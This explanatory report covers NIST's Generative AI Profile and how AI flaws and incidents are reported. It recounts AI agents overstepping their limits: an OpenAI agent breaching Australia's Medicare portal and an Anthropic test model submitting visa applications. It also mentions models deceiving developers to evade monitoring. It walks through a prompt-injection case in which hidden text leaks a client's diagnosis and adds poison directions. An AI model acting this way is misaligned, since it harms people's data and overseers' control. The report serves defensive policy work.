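NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) applies the general framework of January 2023 to generative AI. It begins with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST included only risks for which it saw evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

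| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content presented with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks, misuse or inference of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions |
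| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance, overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Relying on a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally attached to it |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content spread at scale |
| Information security | Attacks that use AI, and attacks on AI systems |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets |
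| Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse material, intimate images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party components that nobody has vetted or can trace |

One flaw can fall under several risks. The leak in Example Assistant falls under information security and data privacy, and also under the value chain if another company supplies the model. An assistant that drops the word "not" from contract summaries falls under confabulation, which NIST uses to include output that diverges from the input. NIST discusses jailbreaks mainly under dangerous content but notes that they also relate to information security.

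The rest of the Profile is mostly tables of suggested actions, grouped under the parent framework's four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities (58 actions), Map covers the system's context and likely effects (39), Measure covers testing (72), and Manage covers the response to risks (43). The functions are divided into numbered subcategories, and the Profile suggests actions for 49 of them.

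In the action ID GV-1.6-003, "GV" stands for Govern, "1.6" is the subcategory on keeping an inventory of AI systems, and "003" marks the third suggested action in that subcategory. Beside each action, NIST lists the risks it addresses. Below each table, NIST names the kinds of work the actions apply to, such as procurement or AI development, because an action for developers may not suit a company that only uses AI.

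Readers cannot rely on the risk tags to find the actions on disclosure. A security team that filters the 212 actions by the "Information Security" tag will get about a quarter of them but miss both of the actions that name CVE. NIST tagged one of those with five other risks, including data privacy and the value chain, and the other with human-AI configuration and the value chain.

### Prompt injection, poisoning and third-party components

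In section 2.9, on information security, NIST separates AI as an attacker's tool from AI as a target. On AI as a tool, it reported in 2024 that language models could already find "some vulnerabilities" and write code to exploit them, which now seems an understatement.

NIST names data poisoning and prompt injection, both typed and hidden, as attacks on AI systems. It notes that researchers have used hidden instructions, like those in the document sent to Example Assistant, to steal proprietary data and run malicious code.

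Like the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, the section refers to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but it also covers risks that aren't tied to a particular product. A finding that language models in general follow hidden instructions therefore belongs in the Profile, even though it can't get a CVE ID. NIST adds that conventional security practices "may need to adapt or evolve", but doesn't explain how.

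Section 2.12 covers components from other organisations, such as datasets, trained models and software libraries. NIST gives several reasons why these are a greater problem in generative AI than elsewhere. Training sets may be too large for people to check, and many products reuse the same few large models because such models are so difficult to train. When a system with many outside components misbehaves, it may be hard to trace the fault to any one of them.

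### What to record, and whom to tell

All 212 actions are voluntary, and many involve setting a policy whose contents the organisation has to work out. The actions relevant to disclosure appear under every function except Map, which is mostly about understanding a system before anything goes wrong.

The most useful action for a customer is GV-1.6-003. For each system in its inventory, an organisation should consider recording the underlying models, their versions and how it accesses them. It should also consider listing known issues from its own bug tracker and from outside sources. NIST's examples are the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), CVE, NVD and the OECD's AI incident monitor. A law firm with such an entry for its AI assistant could recognise that a CVE Record for the underlying model concerns the assistant, even if the record doesn't mention it.

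The firm can fill in the entry only if the supplier reveals what is inside the product. In an appendix, NIST suggests asking suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. However, action GV-1.6-002 could leave the inventory incomplete, because it lets an organisation define exemptions for AI embedded in other software. A firm that exempted all such AI might leave out the assistant in its office programs.

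GV-2.1-001, the other action that names CVE, is about communicating incidents and performance to people downstream, including those the system may affect. It lists the same five databases as channels, but CVE and NVD fit this purpose only loosely because they cover vulnerabilities, not incidents. Neither would record an assistant giving a client false legal advice if no vulnerability was involved. If a vulnerability leads to a leak, CVE can record the vulnerability but not what happened to the client.

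Govern 6 covers suppliers. Under GV-6.1-009, a buyer should check AI vendors and tools against incident or vulnerability databases. Judging suppliers only by their number of CVE Records would penalise those that publish more of their flaws, so it makes more sense to read how a supplier dealt with each flaw. Under GV-6.2-002, organisations should document incidents involving third-party data and systems, and under GV-6.2-003, they should plan and rehearse their response.

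GV-6.2-007 applies most directly to a model that another company hosts. NIST recommends contracts that assign responsibility for incidents and for changes in the system over time, and advises buyers to ask to be notified of serious incidents. With such a contract, Example Office Software might have learned immediately that a change to the model had made its assistant easier to attack, even if the model's supplier refused to assign a CVE ID. A small company may have too little bargaining power to get these terms from a large AI supplier.

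The nine actions under Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, are about finding problems. MS-2.7-007 recommends red-teaming (attacking one's own system to test it) with prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and other techniques. MS-2.7-006 calls for measuring how often the organisation carries out recommendations from security checks and incidents. None of the nine involves telling anyone outside the organisation what the tests found. At least three are about the origin or authenticity of AI-generated content, including a survey of user satisfaction.

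The profile covers reporting to outsiders mainly under Manage 4.3. MG-4.3-002 recommends tracking reported errors, near-misses and negative impacts. A researcher's private report seems to fit best under "near-misses", because their test has shown a fault without harming anyone. Under MG-4.3-001, the organisation checks after an incident whether it followed its procedures for telling others, including regulators where applicable. MG-4.3-003 is about complying with existing legal duties, such as US rules on health-data breaches and crashes of autonomous vehicles. GV-1.5-002 recommends reviewing the response to an incident and its disclosure, then correcting any gaps.

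Appendix A.1.8, on incident disclosure, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly contributes to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. When NIST wrote the appendix, no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents, and the operators of public databases chose ad hoc which ones to track, in some cases by the amount of media coverage. NIST suggested that organisations consider developing guidelines for public incident reporting. The EU has since created a formal channel, but it covers only exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in products, so a harmful summary that involved no security breach would not be reported there.

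### The contents of an incident report

Of the actions in the NIST profile, GV-4.3-002 comes closest to providing a reporting form. It recommends that an organisation identify the minimum contents of an incident report and gives nine examples. The table lists them next to the most similar parts of a CVE Record.

| Example in GV-4.3-002 | Nearest part of a CVE Record |
|---|---|
| System ID | CVE ID (required) |
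| Title | `title` (optional) |
| Reporter | `credits` (optional) |
| System/source | Affected product (required) |
| Data reported | No clear match |
| Date of incident | None, though `timeline` (optional) could hold it |
| Description | Description (required) |
| Impact(s) | Usually in the description |
| Stakeholder(s) impacted | None |

Two of the nine are unclear. NIST expects the "System ID" to be generated automatically, so it is probably the report's number, not a name for the AI system. "Data Reported" may be a misprint for "Date Reported", since "Date of Incident" comes next.

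The lists differ because an incident report describes an event and the people it affected, whereas a CVE Record describes a fault that may have caused many events or none. A CVE Record must include the type or cause of the vulnerability and a public reference. NIST's nine examples include neither of these, nor the product's version. A company could fill in all nine for a leaked contract without recording which version of the assistant leaked it or which model the assistant used. It would do well to add both, along with the CVE ID once there is one, so that it can link several incidents to the same vulnerability.

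*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a dedicated Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Database, which would work much like the NVD but record features specific to AI. It argues that analysts have to examine a model's behaviour and training data as well as its code. That is true of poisoned weights, but a flaw like PyTorch's is in ordinary code and would belong in both databases, so somebody would have to keep the two consistent.

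### No embargo, deadline or CVE template

The Profile has no template for a CVE Record and no table matching its twelve risks to types of report. It sets no embargo and no deadline for acknowledging a report, notifying anyone or publishing. Its risk tags link risks to actions, but a tag such as "Data Privacy" doesn't show whether a leak calls for a CVE ID, a notice to a regulator or an entry in an incident database.

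None of the profile's actions describes how to receive a private report from a security researcher or recommends promising not to sue the researcher. The closest are general suggestions about user feedback and outside input. For example, GV-3.2-004 covers instructions for giving feedback and ways to seek recourse. MG-2.4-003 recommends giving stakeholders a timeline for fixing an issue that has triggered the incident response process, but the organisation chooses the dates.

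The Profile's origins partly explain this. NIST drew on a public working group that limited itself to governance, the origin of content, testing before release and incident disclosure, and the suggested actions mainly address those themes. In 2023, NIST had published separate guidelines on vulnerability disclosure for federal agencies (SP 800-216), but the Profile doesn't refer to them. A company could still carry out all 212 actions without having an address where a researcher could send the hostile document.

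### A disclosure procedure for Example Office Software

To turn the actions into a procedure, a company has to put them in order and supply the missing decisions. Example Office Software might arrange them like this:

| Step | Actions | What the company has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| List each product's models, versions and known issues | GV-1.6-003 | Who checks CVE, and how often |
| Agree on contacts and notices with the model's supplier | GV-6.2-007, MG-2.3-001 | What counts as serious, and how soon to give notice |
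| Log reports, including near-misses | MG-4.3-002, GV-4.3-002 | Where researchers write, and when they get an answer |
| Reproduce the fault and test variations | MS-2.7-001, MS-2.7-007 | Whether it is a vulnerability under the CVE rules |
| Escalate, or switch off a feature | MG-2.4-002, MG-2.4-004 | Which findings justify it |
| Fix the fault and tell customers | MG-2.4-003, GV-2.1-001 | The embargo, the publication date and who assigns the ID |
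| Notify authorities | MG-4.3-001, MG-4.3-003 | Which laws apply, and who watches their deadlines |
| Review the response and the disclosure | GV-1.5-002, MS-2.7-006 | Who leads the review, and by when |

For the right-hand column, the company needs the CVE rules, CISA's guidance and the law. For example, it could promise to acknowledge reports within three business days, as CISA suggests, and make someone responsible for meeting the EU's 24-hour deadline.

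When the researcher's report arrives on 15 September, the company logs it as a near-miss and reproduces the leak. It should then search its server logs for signs that anyone else has used the same attack. If it finds none, the report stays a near-miss and the embargo continues. If a real customer's contract has gone to an outside server, the company has an incident, and both MG-4.3-001 and the EU's rules become relevant.

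Telling customers is the step most likely to cause trouble. MG-2.4-003 suggests giving stakeholders a timeline for the fix, and GV-2.1-001 suggests informing people downstream about incidents, but an embargo limits what the company can tell them. The Profile doesn't address this conflict, so the company's procedure should. During the embargo, the company could share the details only with those needed for the fix, such as the model's supplier, and inform everyone else on the publication date. If attackers are already using the flaw, it could tell customers to turn off image loading before that date, without describing the hidden text.

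A law firm that uses the assistant needs a shorter procedure. The firm would keep the inventory, watch for new records about the products and models it uses, and decide in advance who may disconnect the assistant from client files. It would also need a way to report its own leaks to the supplier, which may not otherwise know that an attack has succeeded.

### Status and revisions

NIST wrote the Profile because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required a generative AI companion to the parent framework. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST left the Profile in place. The Profile was always voluntary, so the revocation did not remove any legal duty to follow it. A customer can still make parts of it binding by writing them into a supplier's contract.

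The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Profile's parent framework. If NIST made the same changes to the Profile, they would affect its coverage of the risks of information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts much more than its actions on disclosure. Despite its title, *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that is still in progress and would keep the four functions.

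In June 2026, NIST's official *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice that version 1.0 was under revision. It still listed the Profile as released on 26 July 2024. NIST also used the page to announce a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a further profile on AI in critical infrastructure. NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework or Profile by early December 2026.

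NIST's newer documents use a different name for AI. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI", but left existing legal definitions unchanged. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated the next day, has the new title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Anyone searching for NIST's current advice therefore needs to try both terms.

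### The draft Cyber AI Profile and other newer guidance

A second NIST profile, IR 8596, deals more directly with vulnerabilities. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 to AI. It separately covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A flaw like the one in Example Assistant belongs to the first of these areas. The 2024 Generative AI Profile, by contrast, puts attacks on AI and attacks that use AI under a single risk.

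The draft follows the functions, categories and subcategories of the Cybersecurity Framework, which covers vulnerability reports more directly than the AI framework does. Outcome ID.RA-08 calls for processes to receive, analyse and respond to vulnerability disclosures, and ID.RA-01 calls for an organisation to identify, validate and record vulnerabilities in its assets. Together they cover private reporting, which the 2024 Profile leaves out, but neither sets an embargo or a deadline.

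IR 8596 is a preliminary draft. Megas and colleagues invited comments from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026 and planned to use them to write an initial public draft, which NIST does not appear to have released. They do not intend the finished version to replace existing frameworks, so an organisation would have to use it alongside the Profile.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, treats reporting as a separate stage. The last three of its ten voluntary practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

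These practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies or security measures. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker. If an agent uploaded a client's contract, that could be a control incident if the agent had misjudged its task, but not if hidden text in a document had caused the upload, even though the client would suffer the same loss.

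NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of a May 2026 meeting where more than 400 participants discussed attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunction. NIST's future work includes updating its general guide to incident response (SP 800-61), improving information sharing about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. NIST therefore still regarded some of the questions in Appendix A.1.8 as open more than two years after the Profile.

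Researchers may also get a more consistent vocabulary for their reports. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on machine learning. The draft focuses on agents and includes an index for citing particular types of attack. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026.

### Criticism and use

There is little published criticism of the Profile's treatment of disclosure. An unsigned online summary, *NIST AI 600-1*, identifies one gap, that the Profile doesn't extend to AI agents, and this is largely right. The Profile covers prompt injection that runs code, and MS-2.7-001 includes "autonomous agents" in a list of threats, but no action deals with what an agent may do without a person's approval. The CVE Records for Amazon's Strands tools and MoviePilot show that some of the most serious flaws arise when agents act without that approval.

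There is some evidence that organisations use the Profile. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the Profile's actions, one by one, to controls in the framework's catalogue of security and privacy measures. A company that uses the catalogue can see which of its existing controls correspond to NIST's suggestions. The mapping suggests demand for the Profile among compliance teams, but it can't show whether those teams disclose more vulnerabilities or incidents as a result.

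## Matching the profile's twelve risks to reporting routes

A researcher who finds that Example Assistant leaks contracts has a clear route to a CVE Record. A job applicant who suspects that a hiring tool rejects older people has no such route, and neither does a law firm that signed a bad contract because of a garbled summary. The Profile covers all three problems but doesn't specify where to report each one.

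### A route for each risk

The table matches each of the Profile's twelve risks to the reporting route that seems to suit it best. The matches are an editorial interpretation that neither NIST nor the CVE Program has endorsed. A "safety channel" is a form or address where a developer accepts reports about what its model writes or does, rather than about security weaknesses in its products. An "incident database" is a public collection of cases in which AI contributed to harm.

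| Risk | Main route | CVE Record? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Developer's safety channel | Usually not | The answer itself is the danger, and publishing the prompt would help people to get it |
| Confabulation | Developer's safety channel; incident database after harm | Usually not | A false answer gives an attacker no access to anything |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Developer's safety channel; incident database after harm | Usually not | An ordinary jailbreak has no security impact |
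| Data privacy | CVE Record; also a regulator if real people's data leaked | Yes, if a product defect exposes the data | Exposure is a loss of confidentiality |
| Environmental impacts | None | No | Energy use is a cost of running the product, so there is no fault to reproduce |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Regulator if the law forbids the discrimination; otherwise the developer's safety channel | Usually not | Unequal results don't break a security policy |
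| Human-AI configuration | Incident database after harm | Usually not | The harm depends on how much people trust the product |
| Information integrity | Incident database | Usually not | People spread falsehoods with a product that works as designed |
| Information security | CVE Record | Yes, for attacks on an AI product | This is what the CVE Program is for |
| Intellectual property | None; the rights holder can complain to the developer or sue | Only if a defect exposes trade secrets | Copying is a legal dispute, and a court has to settle it |
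| Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Police or regulator | Usually not | The images may be illegal to make, keep or send |
| Value chain and component integration | CVE Record for a vulnerable component; otherwise none | Yes, if the component has a vulnerability | Customers need to know which products contain it |

Only some of the problems under information security, data privacy and the value chain can lead to CVE Records. For example, information security includes the use of a model by criminals to write phishing emails. The model has no defect in that case, so a report should go to its developer, who can close the criminals' account.

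Data privacy covers more than leaks, and NIST points out that a model can correctly infer private facts by combining scattered sources, even if those facts were never in its training data. If a chatbot works out a stranger's illness from their public posts, a CNA would have little to record because no product has exposed a stored secret, though a data-protection regulator might take an interest. In the value chain, PyTorch's flaw in loading model files got a CVE ID. A supplier's refusal to reveal where its training data came from is not a vulnerability, so the customer has to seek a remedy through the contract.

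Most of the other risks involve harm without a security breach. One of NIST's examples of confabulation is a faulty summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. For information integrity, NIST cites a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon. The image briefly moved the stock market, but the program that made it had done what its user asked.

Bias raises a further difficulty. NIST notes that an AI incident can happen to one person or build up across many. A single rejected applicant can't show that a hiring tool discriminates. Somebody has to compare the results for many applicants, and the incident may have no single date.

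An attacker can turn almost any of these harms into a security matter. A model with poisoned weights might reject applicants from one town only when a trigger appears in the job advertisement. A hostile web page might trap an agent in an endless loop, which wastes electricity and makes the agent unavailable. It is therefore more useful to ask whether somebody could cause the harm by exploiting a defect in a particular product than to ask which of NIST's twelve risks it falls under.

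### One attack, four reports

Suppose a counsellor at a charity uses Example Assistant to summarise a letter. Hidden text in the letter instructs the assistant to open a client's file and put the client's name and diagnosis in an image's address. The text also contains a jailbreak that makes the model end its summary with directions for making a poison. One prompt injection has leaked personal data and produced dangerous content, and no single recipient of a report can deal with both.

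| Report | Sender | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The finder | Example Office Software, which publishes a CVE Record after the embargo | The letter, the product's version and settings, the number of attempts and successes |
| Jailbreak | The finder or Example Office Software | The safety channel of the model's developer | The jailbreak's wording, the model's version, the forbidden answer |
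| Data breach | The charity | The data-protection regulator | Whose data leaked, what kind and when |
| Incident | Anyone who knows of the harm | An incident database, after the embargo | What happened and whom it affected |

A researcher who runs the attack on an invented client's file needs only the first two reports. If a real client's diagnosis has leaked, the law may also require the charity to report it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the charity would have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

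The poison directions do matter slightly to the CVE Record. In an ordinary jailbreak, the user asks for the forbidden text, but here a stranger has changed what the counsellor reads, which is a loss of integrity. If the CNA rates that loss as low, the CVSS 3.1 score for the leak rises from 6.5 (medium) to 7.1 (high). The description should state that an attacker can add text to the assistant's answers, but it doesn't need to mention poison.

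Version 3.4.2 stops the leak, but hidden text can still alter the summary. Giving this remaining vulnerability its own CVE ID seems better than leaving 3.4.2 marked as affected, because customers could then see that the update fixed the more serious one.

The finder should give both companies the same publication date, because a public account of the jailbreak that included the letter would also reveal the vulnerability. If the jailbreak works on competing models, their developers need a report too, and the finder will probably have to contact each one separately.

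### Reporting channels outside CVE

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. It found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' systems could plausibly have the same flaw. The table shows five of the twelve, along with FLARE-AI, the system Longpre and colleagues built in response.

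| Channel | What it collects | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Shares or coordinates reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Failures, vulnerabilities and harms in any AI system | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents that have appeared in the news | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's content form | Output from OpenAI's systems that breaks its policies | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
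| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents, mainly attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any product | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw or incident in any AI system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

AVID sorts its cases into security, ethics and performance, so it could accept both the leaking assistant and the biased hiring tool. The AI Incident Database is better suited to the garbled contract, provided a journalist has written about it. Press coverage favours dramatic failures at well-known companies. A firm that loses money because of a bad summary has good reason not to tell the press, so readers can't judge from the database how common such losses are.

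Longpre and colleagues interviewed AI researchers, many of whom didn't know that the reporting channels existed, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. This suggests that use is low, though the study did not count the reports each channel receives. Some researchers post jailbreaks on social media instead. Longpre and colleagues conclude that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

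The forms also tend not to ask for the information recipients need. A developer that receives a report about Claude, for instance, needs to know the model's version, the mode, the product the reporter used, and sometimes the country, because laws differ. Most forms ask only for the model's name. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask whether the flaw is public or soon will be, which recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first.

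Few of the systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material. This is a serious omission, because even possessing such an image as evidence may be a crime. A researcher who gets an image generator to produce one should not attach it to a report.

Longpre and co-authors proposed a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers, and better ways to distribute reports in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could use tags to distribute them. For example, Meta might subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to every report tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

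FLARE-AI is a working version of this idea. The reporter first says whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs them to the proper authorities and accepts nothing further. Otherwise, the reporter says whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The answers determine which of four kinds of report they fill in: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, which is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

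The finished report is a machine-readable file. The reporter can download it without leaving a copy on the server, or choose which of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases to send it to. For a security flaw, the file can include the details a CNA needs for a CVE Record. In the charity's case, one form could therefore replace several, though the finder should still consider whether every recipient needs the jailbreak's wording. FLARE-AI doesn't send reports directly to regulators because it doesn't produce them in the formats regulators require.

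FLARE-AI's design is based on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a thorough one, so it has six required fields and many optional ones. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. It is still unknown whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues list that as future work.

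### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In an older proposal, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) went beyond a shared form and called for a whole process for disclosing AI flaws. They modelled it on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, with a public list called Common Flaws and Exposures as the counterpart to CVE. They argued that the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability at the time left out many of the most important reports about bias because it required harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

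They also argued that a single bad output proves little, because people expect a model to make some mistakes. Their example is a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is almost useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for more training data. A report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more valuable. But some outputs are so unacceptable that even one is worth reporting.

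Cattell and colleagues therefore defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Developers would publish the intent and scope in an extended *model card*, a standard description of a model. Reporters would have to show that a problem was statistically valid, and an independent panel would settle disputes. If many people used a model for something its developer hadn't foreseen, the scope could expand to include that use.

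The definition gives developers a lot of control because they can exclude many complaints by stating a narrow scope. The expanding scope and the panel are meant to limit this control. The panel also addresses a weakness in letting vendors decide. Cattell and colleagues point out that a vendor might reject a valid report by citing statistics that nobody else can check, and that a reporter might present a few ordinary errors as proof of bias.

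Organisers tested the approach at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 2024. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received model cards, prepared statistically valid reports and could take disputes to an independent panel. The event showed that the process can work for a few days with willing participants. It is much less certain that a company would accept an outside panel's verdict on a commercial product.

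### Legal duties to report incidents

Reporting a flaw through any of these channels is voluntary. Some laws require developers to report incidents, but they set a high threshold, and many of the duties are recent or haven't taken effect yet.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
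| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones) | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |

The EU AI Act is separate from the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers exploited vulnerabilities. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category matters most for the Profile's risks because it could cover a hiring tool that illegally discriminates, which no CVE Record would cover.

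That protection has been delayed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from December 2027 for systems used for purposes such as hiring, and from August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect before then. Article 55 already covers the developers of the largest models, who report to the European Commission's AI Office.

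SB 53 covers fewer events. A developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services if, for example, someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of a model, but only if this results in death or injury. The developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even if nobody is hurt, the developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An ordinary jailbreak, even one that yields weapons instructions, isn't reportable unless somebody uses the instructions to cause a disaster.

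### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

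If the agent got in through a vulnerability in the portal, a CVE Record could in principle describe it. The record would list the portal as the affected product, and would be the same if a person had found the vulnerability. It would not explain why an AI agent was attacking a government website or why the government didn't know for three months. OpenAI's customers also could not have protected themselves by installing an update. The event belongs in an incident report that gives the agent's task, its actions, the data it reached and the date OpenAI noticed.

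The laws in the table would probably not have helped Australia. SB 53's rule on loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or injury, and a breach with minor effects may not be "serious" under the EU AI Act. Even if the breach had met either threshold, the reports would have gone to California or Brussels. A government whose systems an agent enters needs a direct warning, which neither law provides for.

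In a second case, one of Anthropic's test models submitted 19 US visa applications in August 2026 and one in May through a public form on the State Department's website. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the department processed none of the applications and that the model did not compromise its systems. The form worked as intended, so there was no vulnerability for a CVE Record to identify.

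Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October. The next day, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting a week later. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the government will probably comply, but it is much less clear what would happen to one that didn't.

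The task force also plans a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If built as described, it would accept a type of report that CNAs usually decline. But nothing announced so far would make the reports available to customers or other developers.

### The planned US information-sharing centre

Many American industries have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which companies warn each other about attacks. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan gave the job of creating it jointly to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

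In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen described the centre as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and told reporters that he didn't know when it would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). It does not appear to have opened by early December. Until it opens, companies can use a voluntary process that CISA (2025) published for sharing AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its partners.

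The government has moved faster on vulnerabilities that AI finds. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 published in the Federal Register, gave officials 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that by mid-July the administration had set up a group of AI developers and providers of essential services to share such findings. The clearinghouse could handle PyTorch's flaw, which is in ordinary code, but the order doesn't mention jailbreaks, bias or agents that act without instructions.

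In August, an industry alliance that includes NVIDIA proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026).

All of these efforts depend on companies being willing to admit problems. A 2015 law protects them from liability when they share certain cyber threat information, but it is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. The task force adopted no new protection. The 2015 law covers threat indicators and defensive measures, so even if Congress extends it, a company that shared evidence of a biased model would probably gain nothing from it.

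The task force also doesn't include CISA, the agency that knows most about this subject. CISA pays for the CVE Program and runs the voluntary process for AI reports. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA.

### One system or several?

People who want better reporting for AI disagree about whether security and safety flaws belong in the same system. Palo Alto Networks would extend CVE and connect the planned AI centre to existing arrangements, because organisations already use them. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* similarly favours the existing centres, of which IT-ISAC is one. Both proposals concern attacks, and their argument is weaker for bias or false statements, since a security team that handles malware well has no particular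 skill in judging whether a hiring tool is fair.

This is why Cattell and colleagues argue for a separate system. A CNA can usually confirm a vulnerability by repeating the attack, but to confirm bias, somebody has to choose the groups to compare, collect enough results and decide how large a difference is acceptable. The remedies also differ, because a developer may have to retrain the model or stop offering it for a certain purpose, and neither is easy to record in a list of fixed versions.

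The main argument against separation is that reporters often can't tell which kind of flaw they have found. The charity's letter involved both kinds. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of reports, and Longpre and colleagues found that more than one of OpenAI's channels may cover the same problem. If a report goes to the wrong team, that team may not forward it.

A shared system has its own risks. A central store of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't keep copies. Large companies can also connect their software to such a system more easily than small ones can. Any common form has to use a definition of harm that others may dispute.

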